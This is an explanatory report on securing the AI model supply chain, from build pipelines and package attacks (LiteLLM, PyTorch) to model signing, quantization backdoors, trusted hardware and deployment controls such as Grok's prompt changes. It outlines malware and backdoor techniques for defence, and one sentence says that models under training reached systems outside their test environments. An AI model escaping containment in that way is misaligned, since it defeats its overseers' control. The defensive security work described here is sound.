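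The attack works because control of one system gives control of the other three. A company can prevent that by having the evaluation team store its results and the digest of the model it tested under a separate account. The build server then can't rewrite the results, and a different model won't match the digest. Filters and alerts need separate accounts for the same reason.

Real attacks have mostly started with packages. In an early case, in December 2022, the target was PyTorch's nightly version, a test build published daily. It needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch developers hosted on their own server. An attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install packages, and the installer downloaded that one instead. For about five days, people who installed the nightly version on Linux could get malware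 that collected SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and sent them out disguised as address lookups. The attack didn't affect PyTorch's stable version.

### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use many language models through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts the library's downloads at more than 95 million a month. LiteLLM doesn't train models, but a team might use it to generate synthetic data or to have one model grade another. It often holds keys for several AI services, which makes it attractive to thieves.

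The usual account of the attack in March 2026 starts with another company's product, a scanner called Trivy that looks for known security flaws in software:

1. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. It didn't cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua's explanation, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), is that the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to copy the new ones.
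2. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used its access to spread a malicious version of Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, it also moved existing version labels so that they pointed to the malicious release.
3. LiteLLM's build server ran Trivy automatically. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in their company's setup. The server didn't ask for a particular version of Trivy, every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read them.
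4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8.
5. Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded the altered file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.
6. The malware collected secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) lists SSH keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, command histories and credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It also lists secrets from Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run jobs on groups of machines.

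The third step is likely but unproven. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked a sample of the build server's logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every run had installed the clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run in a build outside the sample or arrived by another route.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch reported the malware after it crashed his computer. The crash was caused by the attackers' mistake, a bug in the startup file that made it launch ever more copies of itself.

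Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were online for about 40 minutes. But Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the discovery came at 11:48 UTC and that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Even if only the discovery time is right, version 1.82.7 was online for more than 40 minutes.

### How many organisations lost something

The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, CloudSEK stresses that these figures are its reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification. They don't count confirmed thefts. SOCRadar gives the larger figure as about 434,000 pipeline files, and because one pipeline can have many files, the number of pipelines may be much smaller.

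There is better evidence that attackers stole a lot of data. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A link to a company's domain doesn't prove that anybody broke into its systems, since a supplier's files could also mention the domain. CloudSEK's list of potentially affected companies includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, but being listed doesn't mean that either company has confirmed harm. None of these counts shows that an attacker used a stolen key to alter a model or its training data.

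A separate attack in May did reach an AI laboratory's own software. Attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, along with more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the package.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a private release repository, signed container images and a publishing account that worked only from one office laptop. On 21 October 2026, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

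On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff removed the file but never revoked the key. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the system and take a token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. If the agent had used its own limited account, the stolen token would have given the attacker much less access.

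The attacker then ran automated scripts in LiteLLM's repositories to steal similar tokens from two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, dates these scripts to 11 days before the release. An alert on unfamiliar scripts could therefore have given the defenders more than a week's warning. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces all three stolen tokens back to the key from May. LiteLLM first suspected a leak through its log files, and early news reports repeat that explanation.

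Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could release fixes daily. The attacker used one token to change the release process, another to approve the release and a third to delete the records. The changed process took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. Two-person approval helps only if a thief can't use one account to get into the other, and here one stolen token led to the other two.

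The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and Martin cites an estimate by the cloud security firm Wiz that it was downloaded 49,000 times. The number of victims is different, because automatic builds may download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. The malware also looked for login files belonging to coding agents such as Codex and Claude.

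### Which safeguard would have stopped which step

| Safeguard | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with digests | Keeps the malicious Trivy out of LiteLLM's build, and the malicious LiteLLM out of users' systems | Keeps the malicious LiteLLM out of users' systems |
| A week's delay before adopting new releases | The same | The same |
| Isolated build steps | The scanner can't read the publishing credentials | Little effect, because the attacker controlled the release process |
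| Short-lived publishing credentials | A stolen credential soon expires | No effect, because the release process obtained valid ones |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Stolen secrets can't leave the build server or users' machines | Stolen secrets can't leave users' machines |
| Independent rebuilding | Shows that the package doesn't match the public source | The same |

The entries for Trivy assume that the usual account of March is right.

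Pinning a package means naming the exact version that a build may install. A version label alone isn't enough, because whoever controls the repository can point it to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. If the build also stores the digest of the approved file, the installer rejects any other file under that name. The pins must also cover each package's own dependencies. There is some direct evidence from the March attacks that pinning works. LiteLLM's maintainers told BoostSecurity Labs that the project's official container image was unaffected because its build pinned its packages. However, pinned software doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates the pins.

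Delaying the installation of new releases works because people often discover malicious ones quickly. All three malicious versions of LiteLLM were gone from PyPI within about three hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them out. Trivy's malicious release was already five days old when LiteLLM's build supposedly ran it, so blocking that step would have required a longer delay.

A few hours online can still affect many companies, because build servers install packages all day. Suppose that a company's servers always take the newest version and install it at random times. If the bad version is online for t minutes of a day, the chance that at least one of n installations gets it is

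1 − (1 − t ÷ 1,440)ⁿ.

| Time online | One installation that day | 20 installations that day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (LiteLLM's figure for March) | 2.8% | 43% |
| 104 minutes (October) | 7.2% | 78% |
| 3 hours (Integrity360's timeline for March) | 12.5% | 93% |

A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to let those through. Somebody also has to examine new releases during the delay, because otherwise users would install the same malware a week later.

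Isolation and short-lived credentials work best together. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so a compromised scanner would have nothing valuable to steal. They also planned to use PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, in which the build server proves its identity and receives a credential that expires within minutes. This removes the permanent publishing credential that LiteLLM believes the attackers stole in March. Trusted Publisher didn't help in October, because the request came from the right build server and PyPI had no way to check who was controlling it.

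Blocking outbound traffic means allowing a machine to contact only the addresses on a short list. Blocking web traffic alone would not have stopped the PyTorch malware, which sent its data through address lookups that many networks still allow. The October malware regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to download. Many companies would allow GitHub, so that request would get through, but a strict list would still block the download.

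Strict isolation suits training because a job needs few outside connections once it has its data. A company can cut the training machines off from the internet and keep approved packages on an internal server, which checks digests and enforces the delay for everyone. The isolation must also contain the model, because in 2026 models under training reached systems outside their test environments.

Independent rebuilding would have exposed both attacks on LiteLLM. Someone who doesn't control the original build server rebuilds the package from the public source and compares the result with the published file. The malicious code in March was missing from the public repository, and the official source for version 1.107.0 was also clean. The comparison needs a build that produces identical files each time, or a reviewer who can explain the differences. It protects only users who wait for the result.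 It would also miss malware in the public source, because both files would contain it.

### What the SLSA levels promise

Most users won't rebuild every package, but they can ask for a package's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was built. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from OpenSSF, ranks how far users can trust these records. Each of its build levels includes the requirements of the levels below it.

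| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of the source, the build system and the steps | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version, but anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates the record and signs it | Someone altering the package or its record after the build |
| 3 | A service that keeps builds apart and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | A malicious build step forging the record or interfering with another build |

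An early draft had a fourth level, which required a build sealed off from outside influences and a review of every change by two people. Version 1.0, published in 2023, left it out.

If LiteLLM had offered SLSA Level 2 provenance records at the time of the March attack, users could have rejected any package without one, and an attacker who had stolen only the publishing credential couldn't have made a valid record. After the attack, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance to its pipeline.

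The October incident shows why a build record's contents matter as much as its signature. According to Help Net Security, build records for the malicious container image named Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A program that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the image, but one that also required the source to be BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen, would have rejected it.

SLSA's build levels cover how an artifact is built and don't require its source code to be safe. They also apply to one artifact at a time, so a Level 3 container image can include a package with no provenance. A training team therefore has to set requirements for the packages as well.

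### Why a training run is harder to check than a build

Compiling a program usually takes minutes or hours, on a machine that the build service can delete afterwards, but training a large model can occupy thousands of machines for weeks or months. Machines fail, engineers change settings, and the run restarts from a checkpoint, perhaps with a newer container image. An accurate record has to list every image and setting and the part of the run that used each one. If someone finds a security flaw in a package halfway through, the team must either continue with the flaw or change the software.

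Repeating the run as a check takes about as much computation as the original, and even an honest repetition rarely gives the same weights, partly because of rounding. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training processors split large sums among many small units, and the order of addition can change from run to run. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences grow. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this often slows training and may not help if the repetition uses different hardware.

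Comparing the digests of two trained models would usually give a false alarm, even if neither training run was tampered with. A team can still check exact digests for everything that goes into the run, including the container image, training code, settings and data. It can also build the image and the evaluation scripts to SLSA Level 3, since those are ordinary software.

To check the training itself, a second team could repeat randomly chosen parts of it. Suppose that checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 equal segments and the team repeats 20 of them, at about 2 percent of the original computing cost. If an attacker tampered with 100 segments, the chance of picking at least one is about

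1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

If the attacker tampered with only one segment, it is 2 percent. Even then, the team may not recognise the tampering, because it must allow for rounding differences between the original weights and its own. A change smaller than that allowance will escape notice.

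## Signing models and recording how they were made

Every copy of a finished checkpoint should contain the same bytes, even though repeating the training run rarely gives the same weights. A developer can therefore publish the checkpoint's digest so that users can check their copies against it, as some dataset curators do for their datasets. A signature on the digest also shows who published it.

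### From a checkpoint to a signature

An ordinary digest program reads a file from beginning to end. It splits the file into blocks b₁ to bₙ and computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, bᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value and f mixes the previous result with the next block. The last result, hₙ, is the digest. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so the program can't divide the work among many processing units. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that this takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. For a typical 100-gigabyte model it can take several minutes, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*.

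A Merkle tree is faster. The program computes a digest for each block separately, then combines the digests in pairs, repeating until only one is left. A graphics processor can work on thousands of blocks at once. Updates are also quick. If the 100 gigabytes are split into 100,000 blocks, a change to one block affects only that block's digest and the 17 above it, because it takes 17 rounds of pairing to reduce 100,000 digests to one. Gan and Ghodsi's program, which computes digests on the graphics processor, checked models up to 269 times as fast as a version running on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a company can check a model every time it loads it, which would detect any change an insider made to the stored file after the first check.

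A model usually consists of several files, including the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenSSF's Model Signing project covers them all with one signature. It can use Sigstore, a general system for signing software. The process has five steps:

1. The signing program computes a digest for each file and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signing key to that identity.
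3. The program signs the manifest and stores the signature and certificate with it.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and the identity in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly change old ones.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity.

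An attacker who changes one file would also have to change the manifest, and the signature would then no longer match. An attacker who steals the developer's login can produce a valid signature, but it will appear in the public log, where the developer can find it if someone is monitoring the log.

The user must also load exactly the bytes that passed the check. If a program checks a file on disk and reads it again later to load it, an attacker on the same machine could swap the file in between. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this by computing the digest after the weights are in the graphics processor's memory.

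A valid signature proves that someone with the signer's credentials released these bytes and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that this person was honest or authorized to use the credentials, or that the model is free of backdoors. If an insider sabotages a training run and nobody notices, the company will sign the damaged model and every customer's signature check will succeed.

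### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made, which a signature on the file alone doesn't show. The statement is tied to the artifact's digest. It might state, for example, that a job with a certain code digest read a certain dataset and wrote a certain checkpoint. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes how the in-toto framework uses attestations. The owner of a pipeline specifies in advance who should carry out each step and in what order. A program then compares the attestations with this plan and can detect a skipped evaluation or a step carried out by the wrong party.

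An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as datasets, base models and software packages. It is most useful after an incident. If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a company can search its bills of materials for the dataset's digest and find every model trained on it.

The inventory may still be wrong or incomplete, because a developer can leave out an embarrassing dataset and still produce a valid signature. Records that the training system creates automatically are harder to falsify than a form filled in afterwards, but only if the system protects them. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that the experiment trackers many teams use typically keep unauthenticated records.

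### Why loading a model can run code

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions make the loader import a function by name and call it. A normal checkpoint uses them to call a function that assembles a table of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands and supply a command that downloads malware. The command runs with all the user's permissions while the model is loading, so testing the model afterwards can't prevent the attack.

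A safetensors file contains no executable instructions. It starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers), and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies them into memory without having to call any function named in the file.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes this danger, but the conversion usually requires loading the pickle file, which is best done on an isolated machine. The conversion preserves any backdoor in the weights. A repository can still include harmful scripts alongside a safetensors file, and some models need custom code to run.

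### The admission gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that combines these checks. An artifact must pass the gate before it enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The artifact's supplier provides two sets of claims.

| Training claims: how the artifact was made | Release claims: how to use it safely |
|---|---|
| Datasets, with versions or digests, and how the developer sampled them | Name, version and digest, and optionally the signer |
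| Training scripts and settings | File format, and formats that the gate must refuse, such as pickle |
| Package versions and the container image's digest | Whether the artifact includes custom code |
| Learning rate, batch size and random seeds | Results of malware and package scans |
| Type of processor and its drivers | Results of basic tests |
| Start and end times, and digests of the output | Access it needs to networks, files and graphics processors |

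The training claims are signed in-toto attestations, and the release claims form a bill of materials in the standard CycloneDX format. Because the claims refer to the artifact's digest, an attacker can't attach one model's good record to another model.

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a checkpoint from a public hub, and the checkpoint is an unsigned pickle file. The gate handles it as follows:

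1. It checks the format and refuses to load the file, because pickle is on the forbidden list.
2. It looks for signatures and attestations. There are none, so it can't link the file to a developer or a training run.
3. It scans the file and any scripts that came with it, without running them.
4. It quarantines the checkpoint and writes a record of the missing claims, the scan results and possible remedies. The supplier could repackage the weights in a permitted format, for example, or provide a signature.
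5. If the organisation has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files, it can load the checkpoint there. If the file starts an unexpected program or tries to contact an outside server, the gate changes the decision to block.

If nothing suspicious happens and the team converts the weights to safetensors, the malware risk is much lower, but the checkpoint is still unsigned and could have a backdoor that no scan has found. Tan and colleagues leave such cases to a human reviewer. A signed checkpoint in a permitted format, with complete claims and clean scans, could skip this review.

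The paper is a proposal and reports no measured results. It proposes measuring the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score on that measure, so the planned measurements of delays and false alarms on harmless artifacts will be just as important.

### The false OpenAI repository

On 7 May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a malicious Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the repository showed more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and was among the site's top trending repositories. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", so we can't use them to work out how many people were affected.

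The page told visitors to copy the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. The Python script contained encoded text that eventually led to a program for stealing browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Safetensors would not have protected anyone who followed these instructions, because running the script didn't require loading a model.

A signature check would have helped only if it required OpenAI's signature, because the attackers could have validly signed their files under their own name. Tan and colleagues' gate has suppliers declare custom code, so an undeclared script would be grounds for quarantine. Its optional sandbox might have missed the attack, however, because the malware checked whether it was running in a sandbox or a virtual machine.

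### Quantized models and the original signature

Even a user who finds the right repository may download a file that the model's developer never signed. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, often made by a third party. The third party can sign the new file, but the signature doesn't show that the file was made faithfully from the original weights, since someone who planted a backdoor during quantization could also produce a valid signature.

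To check the file, somebody has to quantize the original weights again and compare the bytes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where Q is the quantized file and W the original weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each tensor, and C is calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. M covers the tokenizer and other parts that aren't weights. E is the environment, meaning the version of the quantization program, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor. If E changes, the same inputs can produce a different file.

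GGUF is the file format of the popular program llama.cpp. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce its file bit for bit. The test partly guaranteed this result, because it required a record of the environment and GGUF has no field for one. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, but none stated the compiler or the type of processor used for quantization.

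By a generous count, the inputs (the original weights and any calibration data) were available for 148 of the 198 repositories. The count fell to 111 if the repository itself had to include the full-precision weights.

### What it took to rebuild eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. All four came from one publisher, who shares the full-precision weights and calibration data and names the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly on x86 processors, common in PCs and servers, and on arm64, which recent Apple computers use. Q4_K_M stores most weights with about four bits each, and Q8_0 with about eight.

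| File | Tensors | Published information only, x86 | Missing settings added, x86 | Missing settings added, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
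| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |

Only one of the eight files matched completely with the published information alone. Adding two missing settings raised that to seven on x86 and five on arm64.

One missing setting was the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher used different precisions for 75 to 100 tensors in the newer models. A verifier can copy the recipe from the file's header, which lists each tensor's precision.

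The other was floating-point contraction, in which the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if it rounds after multiplying and 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. When llama.cpp quantizes a block of weights, it tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. A tiny rounding difference can change which scale it keeps, and therefore the stored weights.

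The file that failed everywhere was made with an older llama.cpp release compiled for the instruction set of the publisher's machine, which Liu and Tsai couldn't identify. The two extra failures on arm64 involved one tensor each. The processors encode blocks of zeros with different bytes, although the values are the same.

Even with the right settings, the verifier needs the publisher's own calibration file. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and found that none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to share the calibration file and include its digest in the signed record.

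Turning contraction off is an easy way to solve much of the problem for new files. In a separate test, it gave identical files on both types of processor for all four quantization formats. In the one model Liu and Tsai checked for quality, it raised perplexity by 0.06 percent, which could easily be due to chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still didn't turn contraction off by default. Liu and Tsai recommend that it do so, and that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of all the inputs and settings. People who independently rebuild the file could then publish their results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to rebuild it themselves.

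### What re-derivation leaves unprotected

The trial covered small models from one publisher, so it doesn't show how many of the 198 files somebody could rebuild by guessing the environment. Liu and Tsai can say only that somebody could rebuild at least three.

When a model can't be rebuilt exactly, a verifier has to tolerate some differences that don't come from tampering, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai's statistical test would have missed up to about two million small changes spread evenly through the weights. An attacker who targets specific weights can need far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by altering only the weights that represent one token, and none of their tests flagged it. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

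Rebuilding only a random sample of blocks would probably miss a single change, as spot checks on a training run would, so it cannot replace a full rebuild.

A matching digest verifies only the quantization step. An attacker can prepare the full-precision model so that it misbehaves only after someone quantizes it. A rebuild then reproduces the attack, and the digests still match. The digests also match if the publisher chose harmful calibration data or altered the template that formats users' messages, because the manifest specifies these inputs but does not show that they are safe. The study did not cover quantization methods that run on graphics processors, and these may not give repeatable results.

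An admission gate that requires a complete quantization record will quarantine all 198 repositories. Without that requirement, a company has to trust the publisher or quantize the original weights itself.

### Trusted hardware

Quantization can be checked by repeating it, because it takes little compute and, with the right settings, produces the same bytes every time. Training takes much more compute and doesn't reliably produce the same bytes, so a customer who wants more than the developer's word needs other evidence, some of which trusted hardware can supply.

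A trusted execution environment isolates a running program from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The processor computes a digest of the software inside and includes it in a signed statement that other computers can check. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, runs training code in such an environment. It records digests of all inputs and outputs, signs the record with a key created by the hardware, and enters it in a transparency log. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its data.

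This guarantees that particular software processed particular inputs to produce the model. The verifier still has to know which software was supposed to run. For example, former colleagues allege that an intern at ByteDance used a reversed optimizer. That would change the code's digest, but the verifier would notice only if it had the digest of the correct code. The guarantee also depends on the hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing.

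In preliminary tests, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8 percent. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and a search-ranking program built on models with about 2 billion weights. Large models train mainly on graphics processors, where support for attestation was still incomplete. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, but Spoczynski and colleagues expected fuller coverage only from newer hardware. Spoczynski and Melara's later design for checking models on graphics processors also leaves hardware attestation to a future Intel technology.

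### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights, and the customer doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters.

The developer first publishes commitments, short values that fix the weights and data without revealing them. A program then expresses the training calculations as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at only a few points, so a false equation passes a test with a probability of at most

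d ÷ p,

where p is the number of possible values for each variable. Here p has 77 digits, which makes successful cheating practically impossible. Some functions in a language model aren't polynomials, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For these, the developer proves that each result appears in a public table of correct values.

The proof covers the whole training step, from the model's prediction to the change in the adapter's weights. It uses whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of addition does not affect the result. This avoids the rounding differences that make it hard to check training by repeating it. However, the method is extremely slow.

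| | Atlas | zkLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The recorded software processed the recorded inputs | The new adapter weights follow correctly from the committed data and weights |
| What the verifier must trust | The hardware, the log's operator and the record of correct digests | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Measured overhead | Less than 8 percent more training time | About 5 to 13 minutes per training example |
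| Largest model tested | About 2 billion weights | 13 billion weights |

For the slowest 13-billion-weight model, Liao and colleagues' system took 249 seconds to prove one training step on one example and another 554 seconds for the commitments. If every example took the same time, proving a run with 10,000 examples would take 10,000 × 803 seconds, or about 93 days on one graphics processor. The customer can check each proof in less than four seconds.

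Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report much faster times. Their system took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, depending on the adapter's size, and combined the proofs into one that a laptop could check in under 0.2 seconds. It can also prove that training respected limits on the data, such as a maximum share of medical texts. The approximations that make the proofs practical raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 percent. Each step normally used 64 examples, while Liao and colleagues needed minutes for a single example, so these times need independent confirmation.

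Neither trusted hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof can show whether the training data is harmless. If an attacker has planted 90 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the developer can still correctly prove that the model was trained on all of them.

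## What has to be secured at deployment

A company can verify every signature on a model and still deploy it on a server that anyone can use. Deployment adds a network address, a set of instructions, connections to other programs and ongoing updates, none of which are covered by training records. The team can secure most of these before customers start using the model.

### Decisions to make before release

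Suppose a shop is about to release an assistant that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The server that runs the model has an endpoint, an address to which other programs send requests. Only the shop's website needs to use it, so the server should require a key with each request and reject any request without a valid one.

The system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation, for example to tell the model what a shop sells. Adding one sentence to it can change the answers every customer gets, without any training. Operators should therefore treat the prompt like code by keeping it in the repository, numbering its versions and having a colleague approve each change.

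Tool permissions determine what the model can do through other programs. If the model can issue refunds, for example, the refund program should enforce the limits, not the model. If that program accepts only the logged-in customer's orders and requires an employee to approve anything above €50, a refund the model issues by mistake costs at most €50.

Updates are safer in stages. Say the assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, and a new version gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 1,000. If the shop switches everyone over at once, about 100 customers get such an answer on the first day. If it sends only 1 percent of requests to the new version, about one does. The chance that the fault appears at least once among those 1,000 requests is

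1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

and after three days it is 95 percent. Somebody still has to recognise the fault, and a backdoor will stay hidden if no customer enters its trigger.

An organization that deploys a new version of a model needs a way to return to the old version if the new one fails. It should save the old model, prompt and settings together, because the new prompt may not suit the old model. It should also rehearse the rollback before release, so that it doesn't discover during an incident that the old version depends on a key or database that no longer exists.

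Retiring a model is easy to forget because nothing breaks if nobody does it. LiteLLM's second compromise began with a key that staff had never revoked. The shop should revoke a retired model's keys and keep its name reserved, so that a program that still requests the old name gets an error instead of a model someone else published under that name.

### How Grok's instructions changed without review

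xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

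Another such incident occurred in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* quotes xAI's statement that somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the problem, which lasted a few hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI restored the previous prompt.

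xAI said that the change had circumvented its existing review process. IT-Online lists the measures it announced:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automatic systems missed.

The second measure matters most. xAI already had a review process in May, so the live system must have accepted a prompt that hadn't been reviewed. According to heise, the company didn't explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access. A server that stores the digest of the approved prompt and rejects any prompt that doesn't match it would block unreviewed changes, just as a scheduler can reject unapproved training settings. Publishing the prompts offers weaker protection, because an employee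 can edit the live copy without changing the public one.

Grok failed again in July, this time without a rogue employee. An update to code that feeds into Grok restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, and the update was live for 16 hours, according to the team's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The team then removed the obsolete code and reorganised the system.

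A reviewer who read only the main prompt file could have missed this, because the instructions came in through other code. Checking the complete set of instructions just before it reaches the model would be safer. All three explanations come from xAI, so they are better evidence of what the company changed than of who was at fault.

### Model servers that anyone can use

Many organisations run models on their own servers with Ollama, a free program that has no built-in check on who is sending requests. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer. However, the standard instructions for its container image open it to other machines, and tutorials often tell users to do the same. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then send requests to the server.

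In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted such servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days when collection failed. Their scanner at Nankai University tried Ollama's default port on every IPv4 address. When a server replied as Ollama does, the researchers requested its version and list of models, but they never sent prompts to the models.

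They found 10,473 open addresses on the first day and 16,059 on the last, a rise of 53 percent. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses. About a quarter of these appeared on only one day, and a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. The yearly total probably overstates the number of servers, since a server can change its address. The daily counts leave out servers on other ports or on IPv6 addresses, and they may include decoys that security researchers set up.

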